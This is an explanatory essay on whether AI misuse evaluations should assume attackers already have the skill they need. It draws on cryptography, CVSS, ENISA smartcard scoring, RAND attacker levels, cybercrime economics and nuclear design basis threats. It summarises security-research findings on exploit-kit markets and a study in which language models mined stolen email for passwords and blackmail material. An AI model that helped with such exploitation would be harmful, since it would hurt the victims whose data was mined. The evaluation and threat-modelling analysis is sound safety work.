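# Should AI misuse evaluations assume that attackers already have the skill they need?

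## Threat models, misuse evaluations and the question of attacker skill

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone do deliberate harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a dangerous pathogen. Leading AI developers run these tests on their new models to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Every such test depends on assumptions about the person asking for help. That person may be a professional intruder who wants a faster tool or a teenager who has never written code, and the same model can help one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

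Computer security has long handled this uncertainty by making assumptions that favor the attacker. Some of its methods assume that the attacker already has the skill and information the attack needs, so analysts can't dismiss an attack just because few people could carry it out. This is the skill assumption. Applying it to AI models raises a difficulty that was seldom as serious with older technology, because the model itself might supply the skill.

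### What an attacker has and lacks

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and how they would go about it. The security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises developers to write down the assumptions in their threat models. These include the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, the attacker's intentions, and where the attacker falls between a beginner and the organised, well-funded groups known as advanced persistent threats.

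Calling an attacker "capable" does not distinguish between several things an attack requires. Suppose someone wants to steal a small firm's payroll records. Skill is the ability to find a way into the server and get the records out. Information is what the attacker knows about the firm, such as which software it runs, where it keeps the records and what the password is. Access means being in a position to try, whether over the open internet, from a desk in the office or through an employee's login. The attacker may also need equipment, money and time, and must intend to steal the records.

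Potential attackers have different combinations of skill, information, access, motive, money and time. A recently dismissed bookkeeper may have the information, a motive and a working login, but no idea how to get past the server's other protections. A professional security tester has the skill but usually no motive. A gang without a programmer can hire one, and a patient attacker can sometimes make up for limited skill by spending more time. Because one of these can substitute for another, an evaluator who assumes the attacker has skill still has to state what they assume about the rest.

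Attackers who use AI models can draw on two kinds of skill. Domain skill is competence in the field the attack relies on, such as virology or network intrusion. It includes tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down as instructions. Elicitation skill is competence in getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can, and a person can have plenty of it while knowing nothing about viruses or networks. A novice is a person without domain skill, though researchers use different cutoffs.

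### An enemy who knows the system

Generous assumptions about the attacker go back to military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use among themselves for years. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and that it "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", as Petitcolas translates it in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (2023). Kerckhoffs meant the secrecy of the tables, code books and machines. The key, a setting that the correspondents agree on and can change at will, stays secret.

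Kerckhoffs's argument was practical. An army that uses its cipher widely puts it in many hands, so every engagement gives the enemy a chance to capture a copy. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. In Petitcolas's modern version of the principle, a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of key, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

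Kerckhoffs's second requirement is a concession about what the enemy knows. He discussed skill separately. He told a story from the Russo-Turkish war, when a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister, who did not know the key, asked one of the ablest codebreakers on his staff to try without it, and the officer read the message within a few hours. Elsewhere in the article, Kerckhoffs complained that French instructors were recommending systems that a codebreaker with a little experience could open in under an hour. He therefore judged ciphers against a competent enemy, but his second requirement does not specify how skilled the enemy is.

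More than sixty years later, the American mathematician Claude Shannon assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that "the enemy knows the system being used". He anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system, and replied that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since users of a system must expect the enemy to discover it eventually.

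Shannon also assumed that the enemy has any equipment needed to intercept and record the signal. In one part of the analysis he gave the enemy unlimited time and manpower, while in a later part he asked how much labour a solution would actually take. He defined perfect secrecy, even against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, as the condition that intercepting the coded text E leaves the probability of every possible message M unchanged, or P(M | E) = P(M). Skill does not help an attacker break such a cipher, so its designer does not need to estimate how skilled the enemy is. Defences outside cryptography rarely come with a proof like that, and the attacker's skill can determine whether they hold.

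### How CVSS treats the attacker

Software security has its own version of the concession. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It is owned by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports the teams who respond to computer security incidents. The part most people see, the Base score, covers the features of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* tells scorers to assume that the attacker has "advanced knowledge of the weaknesses of the target system", including its general configuration and default defences, such as built-in firewalls. The companion *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* also tells them to assume that the attacker has already found and identified the flaw, so the work of finding it does not count. *Common Vulnerability Scoring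 System version 4.0* (2023) refers to "advanced knowledge of the target system", without mentioning weaknesses, and to "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability" instead of just having found and identified it.

Under both versions, the scorer assumes that the attacker has information about the target, but not that the attacker is good at breaking into computers in general, which would be a much larger assumption. One sentence, identical in both versions, goes slightly further. If an attack succeeds every time, the scorer must mark its complexity as low, "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". The mark describes the flaw, so it stays low even if few people could write the program that exploits it.

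Difficulty still affects the score. In version 4.0, a scorer marks complexity as high when the attacker must get around a protective measure, such as randomized memory layout, or first obtain a secret specific to the target. Doing either takes skill, but the scorer records the obstacle rather than the skill.

FIRST handles access quite differently. Scorers grade whether an attacker can reach the flaw across the internet, only from a neighbouring network, only from the machine itself or only by touching it, and they grade what login rights the attacker needs beforehand. FIRST's reason for the first of these is that more people can attack across a network than can get their hands on a device. The Base score therefore takes account of how many people have the access for an attack, and leaves out how many have the skill. (Some other standards do score the attacker's expertise, as part of what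 certifiers call attack potential, a points score for the effort an attack demands.)

### Severity and risk

Severity here means how bad a flaw is under reasonable worst-case conditions. Risk also depends on how likely someone is to exploit the flaw and what they would damage. FIRST added a warning to the version 3.1 guide that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk, after concerns that people were using Base scores this way. From 2007, the payment card industry's security standard required merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more, regardless of who might want to attack them.

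FIRST recommends adjusting the Base score for current threats and the user's own environment. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) says the adjusted score comes "much closer to" risk. In one worked example, a flaw that scores 9.3 when anyone on the internet can reach it drops to 8.7 once the owner records that a firewall protects the device. Many users never see an adjusted score. The US government's National Vulnerability Database, whose page *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", publishes assessments of the Base metrics only.

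The threat adjustment brings attacker skill back into the score. It depends on whether anyone has published or used a working method of attack, because, as FIRST explains in the version 4.0 specification, easy-to-use attack code enlarges the pool of potential attackers by adding "those who are unskilled". When nobody fills in this part of the score, the calculation assumes the worst case. FIRST acknowledges in the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that this means assuming an attacker has a functioning exploit, although only three to five per cent of publicly catalogued flaws have a known one.

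A ready-made attack program supplies skill that an attacker would otherwise need. FIRST treats the appearance of such a program as a change in the threat, not in the severity of the flaw it exploits. An AI model that could write these programs on request, or coach a beginner through using them, would also count as a change in the threat.

### What a model adds

Uplift is how much better a given person can do a task with a model than without it. People learn from their first attempt at a test, so researchers often compare two similar groups instead of testing the same person twice. In the payroll server example, with invented figures, a hundred office workers with no security training get a practice copy of the server, a week and an ordinary search engine, and five of them extract the records. A similar group of a hundred gets the same resources plus a new AI model, and twenty succeed. The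 model's uplift for these people on this task is 15 percentage points. An evaluator could also measure uplift in hours or money saved.

The search engine in this example is the baseline, meaning the tools and help that the evaluator assumes an attacker has without the model under test. The choice of baseline can greatly affect the measured uplift. Suppose the first hundred could also use an older open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run, and which its maker cannot recall. If eighteen of them now succeed, the new model's uplift shrinks to 2 points, though the model is the same. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Amazon builds a baseline into its safety policy by counting only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

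Marginal risk is the expected harm a model adds to what would occur with the tools already available. It takes uplift out of the test room and asks how many people would try. If N is the number of attempts in a year, p the share that succeed and H the average harm from each success, then

marginal risk = H × (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀),

where the subscript 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it. Say that 40 untrained people a year would go after such records and that each theft costs a firm $50,000. With only a search engine, 5 per cent succeed, which makes two thefts. With the new model there are eight, and the marginal risk is $300,000 a year. Against the open-weight baseline it is $40,000. If the model's existence tempts another 20 people to try, thefts rise to twelve and the marginal risk over the search engine becomes $500,000, with the uplift still at 15 points. An evaluation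 in a laboratory can estimate p₀ and p₁. It cannot reveal how many people want to rob the firm.

The comparison becomes harder to interpret when the model is an agent that carries out a task over many steps with tools instead of only advising a person. The person may then contribute little beyond the intent and the request, so a success rate of twenty in a hundred reflects the agent's ability more than the office workers'. AI developers' policies tend to address both help for people with little expertise and attacks that a model conducts by itself.

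### Three uses of the assumption

People use the assumption that attackers are already skilled for at least three purposes, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides have different purposes in mind.

One use of the assumption that attackers are skilled is in testing whether a defence will hold, where it limits what the designer may rely on. Kerckhoffs said that armies must not rely on the enemy's ignorance of the code book. Under the skill assumption, designers also could not rely on the enemy's incompetence. For an AI developer, these defences include the safeguards around a model, and the designer has to decide how capable an attacker they should withstand.

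Rating how serious a weakness is requires a measure that different people can apply and get the same answer. A CVSS scorer at a software company doesn't know who will attack its customers, and doesn't have to guess, because the Base score leaves out the attacker's abilities. Similarly, when an AI evaluator reports that a model can complete some stage of an attack when an expert uses it, that is a finding about the model, regardless of who ends up using it.

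Estimating how much harm a model adds requires knowing how many actual people would try to cause harm, what they can already do, and what they could do with the model's help. The assumption about attacker skill directly affects this estimate because it determines the success rates being compared, with and without the model. An assumption that suits one of these three purposes may be wrong for another, but a developer facing a release deadline may want to use a single evaluation for all three.

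## Security standards that score attacker skill

CVSS leaves the attacker's skill out of its Base score, but smartcard certifiers assign points for it. Smartcards are the secure chips in bank cards, passports and SIM cards. Before a smartcard gets a security certificate, an independent laboratory attacks it and works out how much effort a successful attack would take. Expertise counts toward that effort, so a chip can pass even if a skilled enough attacker could break it.

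Laboratories in the European Union rate attacks on chips using the method in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The method adapts the Common Criteria, which are international rules for evaluating product security. The laboratory adds up an attack's points to get its attack potential, with more points meaning a harder attack. The chip's strength is judged by the working attack with the fewest points.

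### What earns points

An attack earns points for the time it takes, from under an hour to more than four months. It earns more if it depends on closely guarded information. Anything a customer can find on the internet scores nothing, while design details that only a few of the manufacturer's staff know can score 9. Access means getting hold of chips to experiment on, and an attack that uses up a hundred of them scores higher than one that needs fewer than ten. ENISA grades equipment mainly by purchase price. Tools costing up to €10,000 are standard, those up to €200,000 are specialized, and anything dearer is bespoke. (There are also points for attacks that rely on special test chips with some protections switched off or secrets already known.)

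For expertise, ENISA distinguishes three main levels:

- A *layman* has no particular expertise.
- A *proficient* attacker has basic knowledge of how the product's security works and can follow an existing procedure, as long as it describes any adjustments in detail. Someone with enough practice to run off-the-shelf tools from their manuals also counts as proficient.
- An *expert* understands state-of-the-art attacks in depth and can invent a new one, build one from a newly published paper, or rework a complex technique for a different chip. Someone who can operate equipment that takes more than a manual to master also counts.

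A higher level, multiple expert, covers attacks that need specialists from strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

The main difference between proficient and expert attackers is the ability to adapt. ENISA does not expect a proficient attacker to change a method when the target differs from the one in the instructions. Even with complete instructions, the laboratory may rate an attack as requiring an expert if the procedure is very complex to carry out.

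Under these ratings, an evaluator can disregard some weaknesses. FMV, the Swedish agency that runs a certification body, explains that an evaluation for resistance to attackers of "Basic" potential does not consider attacks that need "Moderate" potential or more. The expertise an attack needs can therefore raise its score enough to exclude it, which could not happen if the evaluation assumed that attackers already had that expertise.

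Some evaluators have objected to this. In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) contrasted laboratories, which have limited resources, with real attackers, whom he described as experts with unlimited resources. He also pointed to a rule that evaluators working at the lower levels need not know about attacks described only in conference proceedings or university theses, which criminals can also read. But his description of attackers fits an intelligence agency much better than most thieves, and a manufacturer that had to make a bank card resist every attack such an agency could mount might never finish it.

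### Devising an attack and repeating it

ENISA scores each attack in two phases. *Identification* is devising the attack and showing that it succeeds against the product. *Exploitation* is repeating it on another copy. The general Common Criteria method doesn't separate the two phases, but smartcard users want to know both how hard an attack is to demonstrate and how hard it is to repeat once someone has put a script on the internet.

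ENISA assumes that identification produces a script, which is a step-by-step description of the attack, including the equipment and any mathematics, and that a different attacker then follows it. The first attacker may have spent weeks finding exactly where and when to disturb the chip, but the second can look up both in the script. Exploitation can therefore need less time and expertise than identification. If the first attacker extracts a master key shared by every chip of that type, exploitation scores no points because the script contains the key.

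In a footnote, ENISA calls this full sharing of information "the worst-case scenario" and says that it does not always happen. When attackers are after money, sharing may require rival criminal organisations to cooperate. The method thus makes a limited version of the skill assumption, because it counts the expertise needed to devise the attack but assumes that the next attacker has the results.

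ENISA also limits how long the work of inventing an attack technique can count in a product's favour. A new type of attack may take months of expert work to develop, but later attackers can reuse it on other chips. The certification body therefore sets a date after which that development time and expertise no longer add points, though adapting the technique to a particular chip still can.

The laboratory adds the points for both phases, since together they make up the complete attack. It also has to rate the attack as an outsider would experience it, so it can't assume that criminals have a procedure it privately perfected on similar chips.

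### A worked example

In an invented case scored with ENISA's tables, an expert with specialized equipment needs just under a month to devise an attack on a chip. A proficient attacker with the script and similar equipment can repeat it in under a week. In a second version, an AI model supplies much of the expertise and saves some time. Both versions use only public information and fewer than ten chips, which add no points.

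| Phase and factor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 2 |
| Identification: expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Identification: equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 3 |
| Exploitation: time | Under a week: 4 | Under a day: 3 |
| Exploitation: expertise | Proficient: 2 | Layman: 0 |
| Exploitation: equipment | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 4 |
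| **Total** | **21** | **14** |

ENISA converts the total into a rating, which is the strongest class of attacker that the product resists. A score of 0 to 15 gets no rating, 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. The same chip therefore goes from Enhanced-Basic at 21 points to no rating at 14. Five of the seven points lost come from expertise and two from time.

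Smartcard makers usually aim higher than 21 points. The draft European standard *prEN 50764:2026* (2026) covers smartcard platforms that resist attackers of moderate or high potential. If a chip's lowest-scoring attack totals 31 points and needs an expert in both phases, the experts account for nine of those points. If a layman using a model could do equally well in both phases, the total would fall to 22 and the chip would drop from High to Enhanced-Basic, even if the attack took just as long.

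Equipment still contributes 7 of the remaining 14 points in the worked example. A model can explain what a laser workstation does, but the attacker still has to buy or borrow one and learn to use it. Anyone practised enough to run such equipment from its manual is already proficient by ENISA's definition, which is a reason to doubt the layman's score of zero in the exploitation phase. Scoring the attacker as proficient in that phase would restore 2 points, making 16, and the chip would keep a Basic rating. The rating therefore depends on whether a model can supply practical skill with the equipment as well as knowledge of the attack.

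Attacks on software have less of this protection. With standard equipment throughout, the same example starts at 17 points and falls to 10, and equipment provides only 3 of those 10. This matters because certifiers now use the smartcard method well beyond smartcards, as O'Donoghue (2026) complains in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. He chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices. In one of his examples, an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor combined four flaws. By his rating, identifying each flaw took one expert with standard equipment at most a month.

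The model has no obvious place in the tables. ENISA's definition of equipment includes software and online services, so a cheap subscription to an AI model would presumably be standard equipment. But when an attack uses several types of equipment, the laboratory normally counts only the highest-rated one. A model used alongside a specialized workstation would therefore add no equipment points, while lowering the points for time and expertise. O'Donoghue lists "Agentic AI (new topic)" among the things that affect how long it takes to find a flaw and build an attack, but not under expertise. An evaluator who followed that list and adjusted only the time would score the example at 19 instead of 14.

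### Scales that rate the attacker

Attack potential measures what an attack requires, so a high score for skill means the attack is harder to carry out. Other methods start from the people who might attempt the attack, and a high score there means that those people are more skilled.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, rates the risk of an attack by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. Likelihood is the average of eight scores, each with a maximum of 9. One score rates the expected attackers' skill, from 1 for no technical skills to 9 for experience in breaking into systems. OWASP tells users to assume the worst-case group of attackers, but lets them decide which groups are plausible. More skilled attackers raise the risk rating, whereas in ENISA's tables a product looks safer if attacking it requires more skill.

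The skill an attack requires is easy to confuse with the skill its likely attackers have. In an exchange archived by OWASP (2018), volunteer editors repeatedly reversed each other's changes to the skill scale. One argued that the lowest skill should score 9 because an attack anybody can carry out, such as a one-click attack that a baby could perform, is the most likely. Another replied that the score describes the people expected to attack, and that a separate score for ease of exploitation already covers how hard the attack is. OWASP kept the latter interpretation and now refuses any edits about attacker skill.

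Their argument comes up again when an attacker uses an AI model. An evaluator could treat a beginner with a model as a more skilled attacker and raise the skill score from 1 to, say, 6. Or the evaluator could leave the skill score at 1 and raise ease of exploitation from 3, "difficult", to 9, "automated tools available". The first change adds 0.625 to the average and the second adds 0.75. Making both changes would count the model's help twice.

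NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) rates an adversary's capability on a single scale from very low to very high. The rating combines expertise, resources and opportunities, while intent and targeting have their own scales. In the descriptions of the levels, the three components of capability rise together, so someone who gets sophisticated expertise from a model but has little money and few opportunities doesn't match any of the five levels.

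RAND, a US research organisation, combines even more into its five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It introduced them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on protecting AI models from theft. Each level covers operations up to roughly the strength shown here:

| Level | People and expertise | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
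| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with less expertise | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in various relevant professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
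| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in many ways, but the scale lets a company choose which attackers it wants to stop and look up the defences it would need. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the levels to plan how to protect AI companies' research secrets. Once a company has chosen a level, it takes for granted that attackers have that level of expertise, much as the skill assumption would. It can still decide that defending against OC5 costs too much.

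The attacker levels are less useful for measuring how much an AI model adds to an attacker's ability. OC1 includes both people with no training and hobbyist hackers, and RAND's feasibility scores reflect the most capable attackers in each level. A model that turned a beginner into a competent hobbyist would therefore not change those scores.

A model that did more than that could make the scores out of date. RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was for attackers at each level to find and exploit a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. OC1 scored 1, OC2 scored 2, OC3 scored 4, and the top two levels scored 5. RAND notes that these are estimates of current feasibility, and that new ideas and infrastructure can make existing attacks more accessible. If a model found such flaws for amateurs, OC1's score would have to rise, even though the amateurs still had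 only $1,000 and a few days.

### How far a model resembles a published script

Of these methods, ENISA's treatment of scripts is the closest precedent for a model that supplies expertise. Once an expert has done the difficult work of writing a script, less skilled people can repeat the attack. ENISA therefore lowers the points for exploitation to reflect only the work the script leaves to them, even if they could not have devised the attack alone. An evaluator could likewise score only what a person must still contribute with the model's help. Following the rule on development costs, an evaluator could also stop counting expertise as an obstacle once a capable model that replaces it is widely available.

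A script gives a layman an expert's method for one attack, and a layman who follows it against a slightly different chip may get stuck at the first unexpected result. A model can take that result, suggest a cause and change the next step. ENISA credits only experts with the ability to adapt a method to a new target. A capable enough model makes that ability available to the layman, even for targets that no expert has yet attacked. With such a model, the same person might complete both identification and exploitation without anyone else's script.

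A script's one advantage for the attacker is that someone has already shown it to work. A model's advice may be wrong, and a layman may not notice until the equipment or the chip is ruined. Unless the model is open-weight, its developer also keeps some control that the author of a published script gives up, because the developer can refuse requests or close an account.

A model can adapt its help to the attacker's situation, which makes it more useful than a script but also harder to score. A laboratory can read a script and estimate what an attacker using it would still have to do. An evaluator can't work this out from a model alone, because it depends on the target, what the attacker asks and whether they can recognise a bad answer.

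## The case for assuming a skilled attacker, and its critics

A certifier who scores expertise accepts that some attacks are too difficult for the people likely to try them. The case for the skill assumption is that nobody can safely make that judgement. It has four premises:

1. Defenders do not choose who attacks them.
2. An attacker without skill can hire it, learn it or buy it packaged in a tool.
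3. Underestimating an attacker costs more than overestimating one.
4. A design, or a released AI model, stays in use after today's shortage of skill has ended.

If all four hold, a designer should never count on an attacker's incompetence. Each is true of some attackers and some targets, and the dispute is mostly about how many attackers and targets that is.

### Skill for sale

The claim that attackers can buy skill is the easiest to check, because criminals advertise their services. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this trade developed. Hackers in the 1980s built their own tools. In the 1990s, beginners started with tools other people had made, often with little idea of how they worked, and picked up skill over time. The tools were hard to use, so customers paid for help, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to sell the tool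 and the help together as a service. Some crimes now need only a few low-paid workers with almost no technical skill.

The security researcher Luca Allodi joined a Russian criminal forum and recorded what its members sold (*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, 2018). The goods included 38 packages of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The most popular were exploit kits, which pick out vulnerable computers from a stream of internet traffic, break into them and install whatever malicious software the customer wants. Renting a kit for three weeks cost $694 on average and as little as $150. Exploits sold singly averaged nearly $3,000.

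A few hundred dollars therefore bought a skilled programmer's work, but every exploit on the market used a flaw already listed in the US government's public database. Half of the exploits sold individually appeared at least 75 days after the flaw was listed, and half of those sold in kits appeared at least 294 days after, which gave owners time to update their software.

Getting into the market was also difficult. After Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, the administrators expelled inactive users and admitted people only if a trusted member vouched for them or they had a reputation among Russian hackers. Allodi spent more than six months in affiliated forums, partly in Russian, to get back in. Many rival markets mainly cheat would-be criminals, so a buyer needs to know whom to trust.

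Allodi limits the findings to untargeted attacks, in which criminals use the same few exploits against everyone. Someone who wants to get into one particular company has to adapt the attack to its systems, which ENISA says only experts can do. Such an attacker might still hire an expert, but RuMarket's price list doesn't show how easy that would be. Even in untargeted attacks, each doubling of an exploit's price halved the odds that criminals were using it on a large scale, so evaluators who assume that everyone already has the skill are ignoring a price that matters.

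### How long a shortage lasts

A shortage of skill can also end once a flaw is added to a kit. When the flaw is first published, perhaps only a few specialists can exploit it, but less than a year later, customers who could never have done so themselves may be able to rent a kit that does.

Allodi cites an estimate that attackers exploit only about 15 per cent of published flaws. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams attribute this to the large amount of initial work needed to develop an exploit. An attacker whose exploit still works has little reason to develop another. Their model predicts that mass attackers will usually exploit one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and be slow to take up new ones, and records of real attacks supported these predictions. A designer can't count on attackers remaining unskilled, but many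 weaknesses will go unused even once attackers have the skill to exploit them.

How much this matters depends on how easily the designer can make changes later. A software company can watch what attackers do and then send out a patch, but the owner of a nuclear plant may have to rebuild a wall. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests that states consider designing new nuclear facilities to withstand stronger attackers than their current intelligence indicates, because upgrades may be expensive once a facility is running.

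### Why most people go unharmed

Defenders have no control over which attackers choose to target them. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research criticises the traditional threat model, in which a determined attacker tries every available method against a single defender. With two billion people online, even two million attackers would mean a thousand users for each attacker, so most users can't have a determined attacker focused only on them.

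Florêncio and Herley (2011) started *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* from a related puzzle. In one survey, a fifth of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet fewer than 5 per cent of users are estimated to lose control of an account each year. If attackers exploited every weakness they could, far more people would be harmed.

Their answer is that an attack on a mass scale has to pay on average. In simplified notation, an attacker's expected profit is

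(1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C,

where pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and C is the cost of attacking everyone. The sum covers all the users attacked, including the many who yield nothing.

Florêncio and Herley argue that a careless bank customer can be safe because too few others are like her to make an attack worthwhile. They suppose that 1 per cent of customers use their dog's name as the password to an account holding $100, and that an automated search can find the dog's name for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. Only one customer in a million then meets all three conditions. If a hundred attackers try this, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each can expect about one dollar for every million customers attacked,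 before costs.

An attacker could do better by picking out the careless customers in advance, but Herley shows how hard that is. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among those targets than among the rest. A mammogram is only about 14.5 times more likely to be positive in a woman who has breast cancer than in one who doesn't. Herley stresses that this constraint is "unrelated to his technical abilities", since a brilliant hacker has the same difficulty finding profitable victims.

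A limited version of the skill assumption is compatible with this criticism. An evaluator can assume the attacker is skilled and still conclude that an attack is unlikely because it wouldn't be worthwhile. The mistake is to infer that somebody will carry out an attack because a skilled person could.

The economic argument also depends on how much human work an attack takes, which AI models reduce. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, point out that criminals have had to choose between crude attacks on many people and careful attacks on a few. They tested whether a model could do the careful work, using half a million emails from employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional scanner found just over 300 passwords, and almost a third of its hits were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with over 95 per cent of its hits correct,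 and also found evidence of an executive's affair that a blackmailer could have used. The scanner cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest models $60 to $100, but the price of using models was falling quickly.

A criminal who has already broken into thousands of computers could have a model read everything on them, instead of guessing which owners were worth pursuing. Carlini and colleagues assume a capable cybercrime group, so in their scenario the model mainly adds labour. Their argument therefore required the models of early 2025 to be cheap, but not to match human experts. Drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, Hughes and colleagues had found little disruption of this kind by early 2026. Most of the effect was in trades that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and some romance scams.

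### Claims that no observation can refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) makes a more general objection. Although people can see a system fail, no observation can show that it won't fail in future. For example, refuting the claim that a password needs at least twelve characters to be secure would require a shorter password that is known to be secure, and years without a break-in don't establish that. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim.

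Defences therefore accumulate, because a new attack is a reason to add a measure, but no observation can show that an existing one was unnecessary. There is also no good way to rank the measures, because each depends on its own assumptions about what attackers can do, and people can only argue about which assumptions are more plausible. The combined demands can be absurd. For example, someone with a hundred accounts who followed the advice to give each a different random password of moderate strength would have to memorise the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi.

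The same objection applies to assumptions about attackers. A designer who wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something will discover the mistake when an attack succeeds, but nothing will reveal the opposite mistake. A designer who assumes that attackers already have the skill they need may therefore spend money for decades defending against attackers who don't exist, and never find out.

Herley's remedy is to say in advance under what conditions a measure should make a visible difference. This can be done for some claims about skill. For example, an uplift test may find that a model makes no difference to untrained people, but no such experiment could show that a skilled attacker will never come.

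The security writer Bruce Schneier called the argument in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) "both true and not true". He agreed that it holds in cryptography, where experts can report only that they have failed to break a cipher, and in airport security, where it is easier to demand that everyone take off their shoes than to argue that they can keep them on. But he thought people could still compare the cost-effectiveness of different measures, even if doing so is "more of an art than a science". Jeff Martin, a reader of Schneier's blog, gave an example of a precaution that had lapsed. He said companies used to rush out patches for flaws that let a program spread by itself, but went back to their normal schedule once criminals turned to more profitable attacks.

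Schneier's reply works best for common attacks. Comparing the cost-effectiveness of security measures requires a rough estimate of how many attacks each one prevents. Data like Allodi's can be used to make that estimate for exploits that criminals use against millions of people, but there is very little data for an attack that has never happened and might kill thousands.

The case for assuming a skilled attacker rests on the premise that underestimating an attacker is a worse mistake than overestimating one. That is probably true for a bank's central systems, but often not for ordinary users, who bear the burden of excessive caution every day. Herley distinguishes work that experts do once, such as proving that a protocol is secure, from work that users must keep doing, such as managing passwords. An unnecessary password rule therefore wastes everyone's time for as long as it is in force.

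### Attackers who don't need a profit

Florêncio and Herley explicitly excluded advanced persistent threats, attackers who know the victim, and attackers who want revenge or fame from their model. Someone who wants to destroy a power station doesn't need the average attack to be profitable, and may be content to succeed once.

The argument also doesn't apply to high-value targets. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley explained that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs victims whose value is well above average and easy to see. A central bank or a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens meets both conditions. In a preprint of the article on scale, Herley accepted that the traditional model, in which a determined attacker tries everything, is "appropriate in high-assurance settings".

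The critics and defenders of the skill assumption agree more than their language suggests. Both accept that a dog's name can be an adequate password for most people and that a reactor needs protection against experts. The economic argument doesn't settle how much expertise to assume in those attackers, or how many of them to expect.

### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators answer those questions by setting rules. Since 1979, the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have included a *design basis threat*, a general description of the attackers against whom a plant must "defend with high assurance".

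*§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the Code of Federal Regulations describes these attackers as well trained, including in military skills, and willing to kill or be killed. They know enough to find the equipment they need to reach. They may have help from an insider, automatic weapons, explosives, and vehicles for land and water, and they may also attack by computer. But when the NRC revised the rule after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it left out attacks from the air, as World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. The NRC therefore assumes that attackers are skilled but limits the other means it assumes they have.

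The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) explains how a state can set such limits. Officials begin with intelligence about real adversaries and exclude those who couldn't cause unacceptable radiological harm. They may also exclude those with neither the motivation nor the intention to cause it, though the IAEA urges caution if the adversary is highly capable. But they may not exclude an adversary merely because the existing guards could defeat it, since the operator might later dismiss the guards.

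Officials then combine the remaining characteristics into attackers who could plausibly exist. They don't simply add together the worst features of every group, because no real attacker would have them all. Next they adjust the result for policy reasons. They may assume a more capable attacker because the intelligence is uncertain, or a less capable one because protection is expensive. The state takes the main responsibility for attackers stronger than this, so a plant's owner doesn't have to be able to repel an army.

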